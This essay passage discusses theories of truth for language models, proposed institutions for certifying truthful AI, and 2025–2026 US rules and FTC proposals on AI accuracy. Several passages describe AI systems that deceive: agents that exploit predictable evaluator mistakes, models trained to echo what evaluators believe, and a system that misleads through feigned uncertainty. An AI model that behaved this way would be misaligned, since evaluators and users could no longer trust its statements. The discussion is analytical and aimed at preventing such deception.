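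Munn and colleagues think a language model combines several theories of truth. It repeats what many people have written, which resembles a consensus theory. The workers who judge its answers compare them with what they know about the world, as a correspondence theorist might recommend. They also favour helpful answers, which suggests a pragmatic theory. Munn and colleagues conclude that language models construct "particular versions of truth".

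Munn and colleagues also had models of various sizes complete the phrase "Two plus two equals" 100 times. Larger models were more likely to get it wrong, in some cases as much as a quarter of the time. They attribute this to George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which a totalitarian party can require people to believe that two and two make five. Further training on human judgements removed the error from all but one of the models.

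This is good evidence that evaluators shape what a system says, but not that two and two make five under some version of truth. A model that completes the phrase with "five" may be continuing a quotation rather than asserting anything about arithmetic. Munn and colleagues seem to accept part of this. They warn that if people take the idea that truth is constructed too far, they will deny every claim to truth, and they want developers to test claims against reality, however imperfectly people understand it.

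A deflationist can agree that people construct ground truth if "ground truth" means the labels in a dataset. But the phrase makes it easy to forget that those labels can be false.

### Institutions for judging truthfulness

If systems tend to learn what their evaluators believe, the choice of evaluators matters a great deal. Evans and colleagues, who want AI systems to meet standards of truthfulness, suggest two main kinds of institution. Certifiers would test a system before its release, and adjudicators would examine particular statements that someone challenged after release.

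| | Certifier | Adjudicator |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs to know | how the whole system behaves | what the system said, and in what context |
| What makes it effective | assurance that the released system is the one it tested | power to punish violations |
| How people could abuse it | by requiring "brainwashed" systems | by censoring individual claims |

Other organisations could act like consumer-protection groups, trying to get released systems to state falsehoods and publishing the results. Governments, companies or large numbers of volunteers, as with Wikipedia, could run these bodies. A standard might apply to a whole country or only to one industry or app store.

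All of these bodies would need a way to decide which statements are unacceptably likely to be false. Evans and colleagues recommend letting the system and its developer present evidence, publishing as much of the reasoning as possible, and treating many decisions as provisional. They also think that evaluators should understand any important topic at least as well as the systems they judge. Otherwise, when evaluators can't check a claim, they have to either penalise it and perhaps lose something valuable, or accept it and perhaps be deceived. Friedl and colleagues' results support this requirement, because an evaluation simulator differs from an honest system only where the evaluator makes mistakes. The requirement will be hard to meet as systems become more capable. Evaluators may need help from other AI systems, which will also need to be checked.

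Evans and colleagues compare the worst outcome to the Ministry of Truth in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and describe how it might come about without anyone planning it. In a politically sensitive field, somebody appoints sympathetic judges, who make biased decisions about what is true. Later judges follow those precedents, or rely on AI systems that the same institution has approved as truthful. The original errors could then last long after the first judges have left.

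To prevent this, Evans and colleagues want judges to rely on evidence rather than precedent. They also want AI systems to be free to say almost anything with a suitable caveat. For example, a system could say that the Earth seems flat to it if it added that almost every scientist disagrees. Having several separate institutions would make it harder for one group to control all the decisions, but would also give that group more targets. Decentralised institutions might be harder to capture because their members are scattered and hard to identify.

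A system can mislead people even when it adds caveats. For example, a system that answers nearly every engineering question correctly might tell a driver that it has no idea whether a certain bridge is safe. The driver may then suspect that the bridge is unsafe. If the system has information showing that the bridge is safe, its caution has misled the driver. An adjudicator that penalised only overconfidence would not penalise this answer.

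Public opinion could also distort the judgements of an institution that nobody has captured. If most people in a town love their old bridge and cannot bear to hear that it is unsafe, an adjudicator that depends on their support will find it hard to rule that it is. If the adjudicator also requires AI systems to be consistent, a single popular falsehood could commit a system to many others. A system that denies the bridge is unsafe may have to deny that its steel is cracked, and then that the crack sensors work.

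A more general worry is that political capture, which Evans and colleagues treat as a possible failure of a standard, may be the normal outcome. Control over what AI systems can say is valuable to governments and companies whether or not they care about truth, and an institution with good procedures has no automatic advantage over them. Even an independent institution can reward only what it rates as true under its own procedures, so developers will have a reason to train systems to satisfy those procedures.

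These are good reasons to keep such institutions away from disputed questions. They are weaker objections to what Evans and colleagues see as the main goal, which is to stop systems from making claims that any well-informed person would recognise as far from the truth. Judges are less likely to be wrong about such claims, and outsiders can more easily notice when they are. Evans and colleagues also expect some norms or laws on AI truthfulness to develop anyway, in which case it would be better to design them carefully.

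### Government rules that require truthful AI

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that directs federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. Under the first, truth-seeking, models "shall be truthful" when users ask for facts or analysis, and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under the second, ideological neutrality, models must not manipulate their answers to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

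The order does not define truth, and a deflationist would see no need for it to. The more serious gap is that it does not establish who decides whether an answer is true. Russell Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to carry out the order. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies buy technology. The memo names no judge of truth and relies on contracts and paperwork:

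- Agencies must put the two principles into new contracts for language models, and into existing ones where practicable.
- Vendors must supply documents about the model, its proper use and its known risks.
- Users must have a way to report answers that violate the principles.
- Agencies can ask for more, such as the instructions that a vendor gives the model or its scores on tests of honesty and accuracy.

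If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and the executive order makes the vendor pay for the model's removal. In effect, each agency is an adjudicator for the models it buys. But the memo sets out no procedure for weighing evidence about a disputed answer, which Evans and colleagues thought essential. A vendor that wants to keep its contract has an incentive to train its model to say what the agency's staff believe. Friedl and colleagues showed that the most successful agent is dishonest when its evaluators make predictable mistakes, as agency staff might.

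Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, criticised the memo for not making clear how a model is supposed to meet the truthfulness requirement, and for letting vendors evaluate their own performance. Self-evaluation makes the government less likely to act as an arbiter of truth, but it leaves the judgement to a company with an interest in the result. In May 2026, the Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* applied the requirement to the department's own purchasing. The memo will lapse in December 2027 unless the government extends it.

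These rules apply only to what the government buys, but the policy statement the FTC proposed in July 2026 would also affect products for the general public. The law firm Reed Smith reports in *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* that the FTC believes consumers reasonably expect AI systems to aim at "truthful and accurate outputs". According to the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company that steers its system towards some other goal may deceive consumers even if it is trying to comply with a state law.

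The FTC adds that a company may be able to avoid deceiving consumers by truthfully telling them what its model aims to do. To that extent, the proposal concerns the company's honesty about its product, and the FTC could sometimes enforce it without deciding whether a particular answer is true. But if the complaint is that a company suppressed accurate answers, somebody has to determine which answers were accurate.

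Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the presidential order behind the proposal singled out Colorado's AI law, which the state has since revised. The order asked the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to truthful outputs. Tech Policy Press's *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* finds no serious argument in the proposal that federal law overrides such state laws.

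A group of State Attorneys General (2026) replied to the FTC in August. They agree that consumers value accuracy, but they deny that AI models are inherently unbiased and describe efforts to remove unlawful bias as "a feature, not a bug". For example, a model might learn from old hiring records to rate women as less qualified than men with the same skills and experience. If a state requires the company to correct these ratings, someone who regards the original ratings as truthful will see the correction as a distortion.

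Deflationism helps somewhat here. The statement that a particular woman is less qualified than a particular man is true if and only if she is less qualified than he is. If they are equally qualified, the original rating was false and the correction made it more accurate. A model's original output is not more true just because nobody had adjusted it. But to find out whether a given correction improves accuracy, the FTC or a court would have to look at the candidates' qualifications, and the two sides may disagree about those too.
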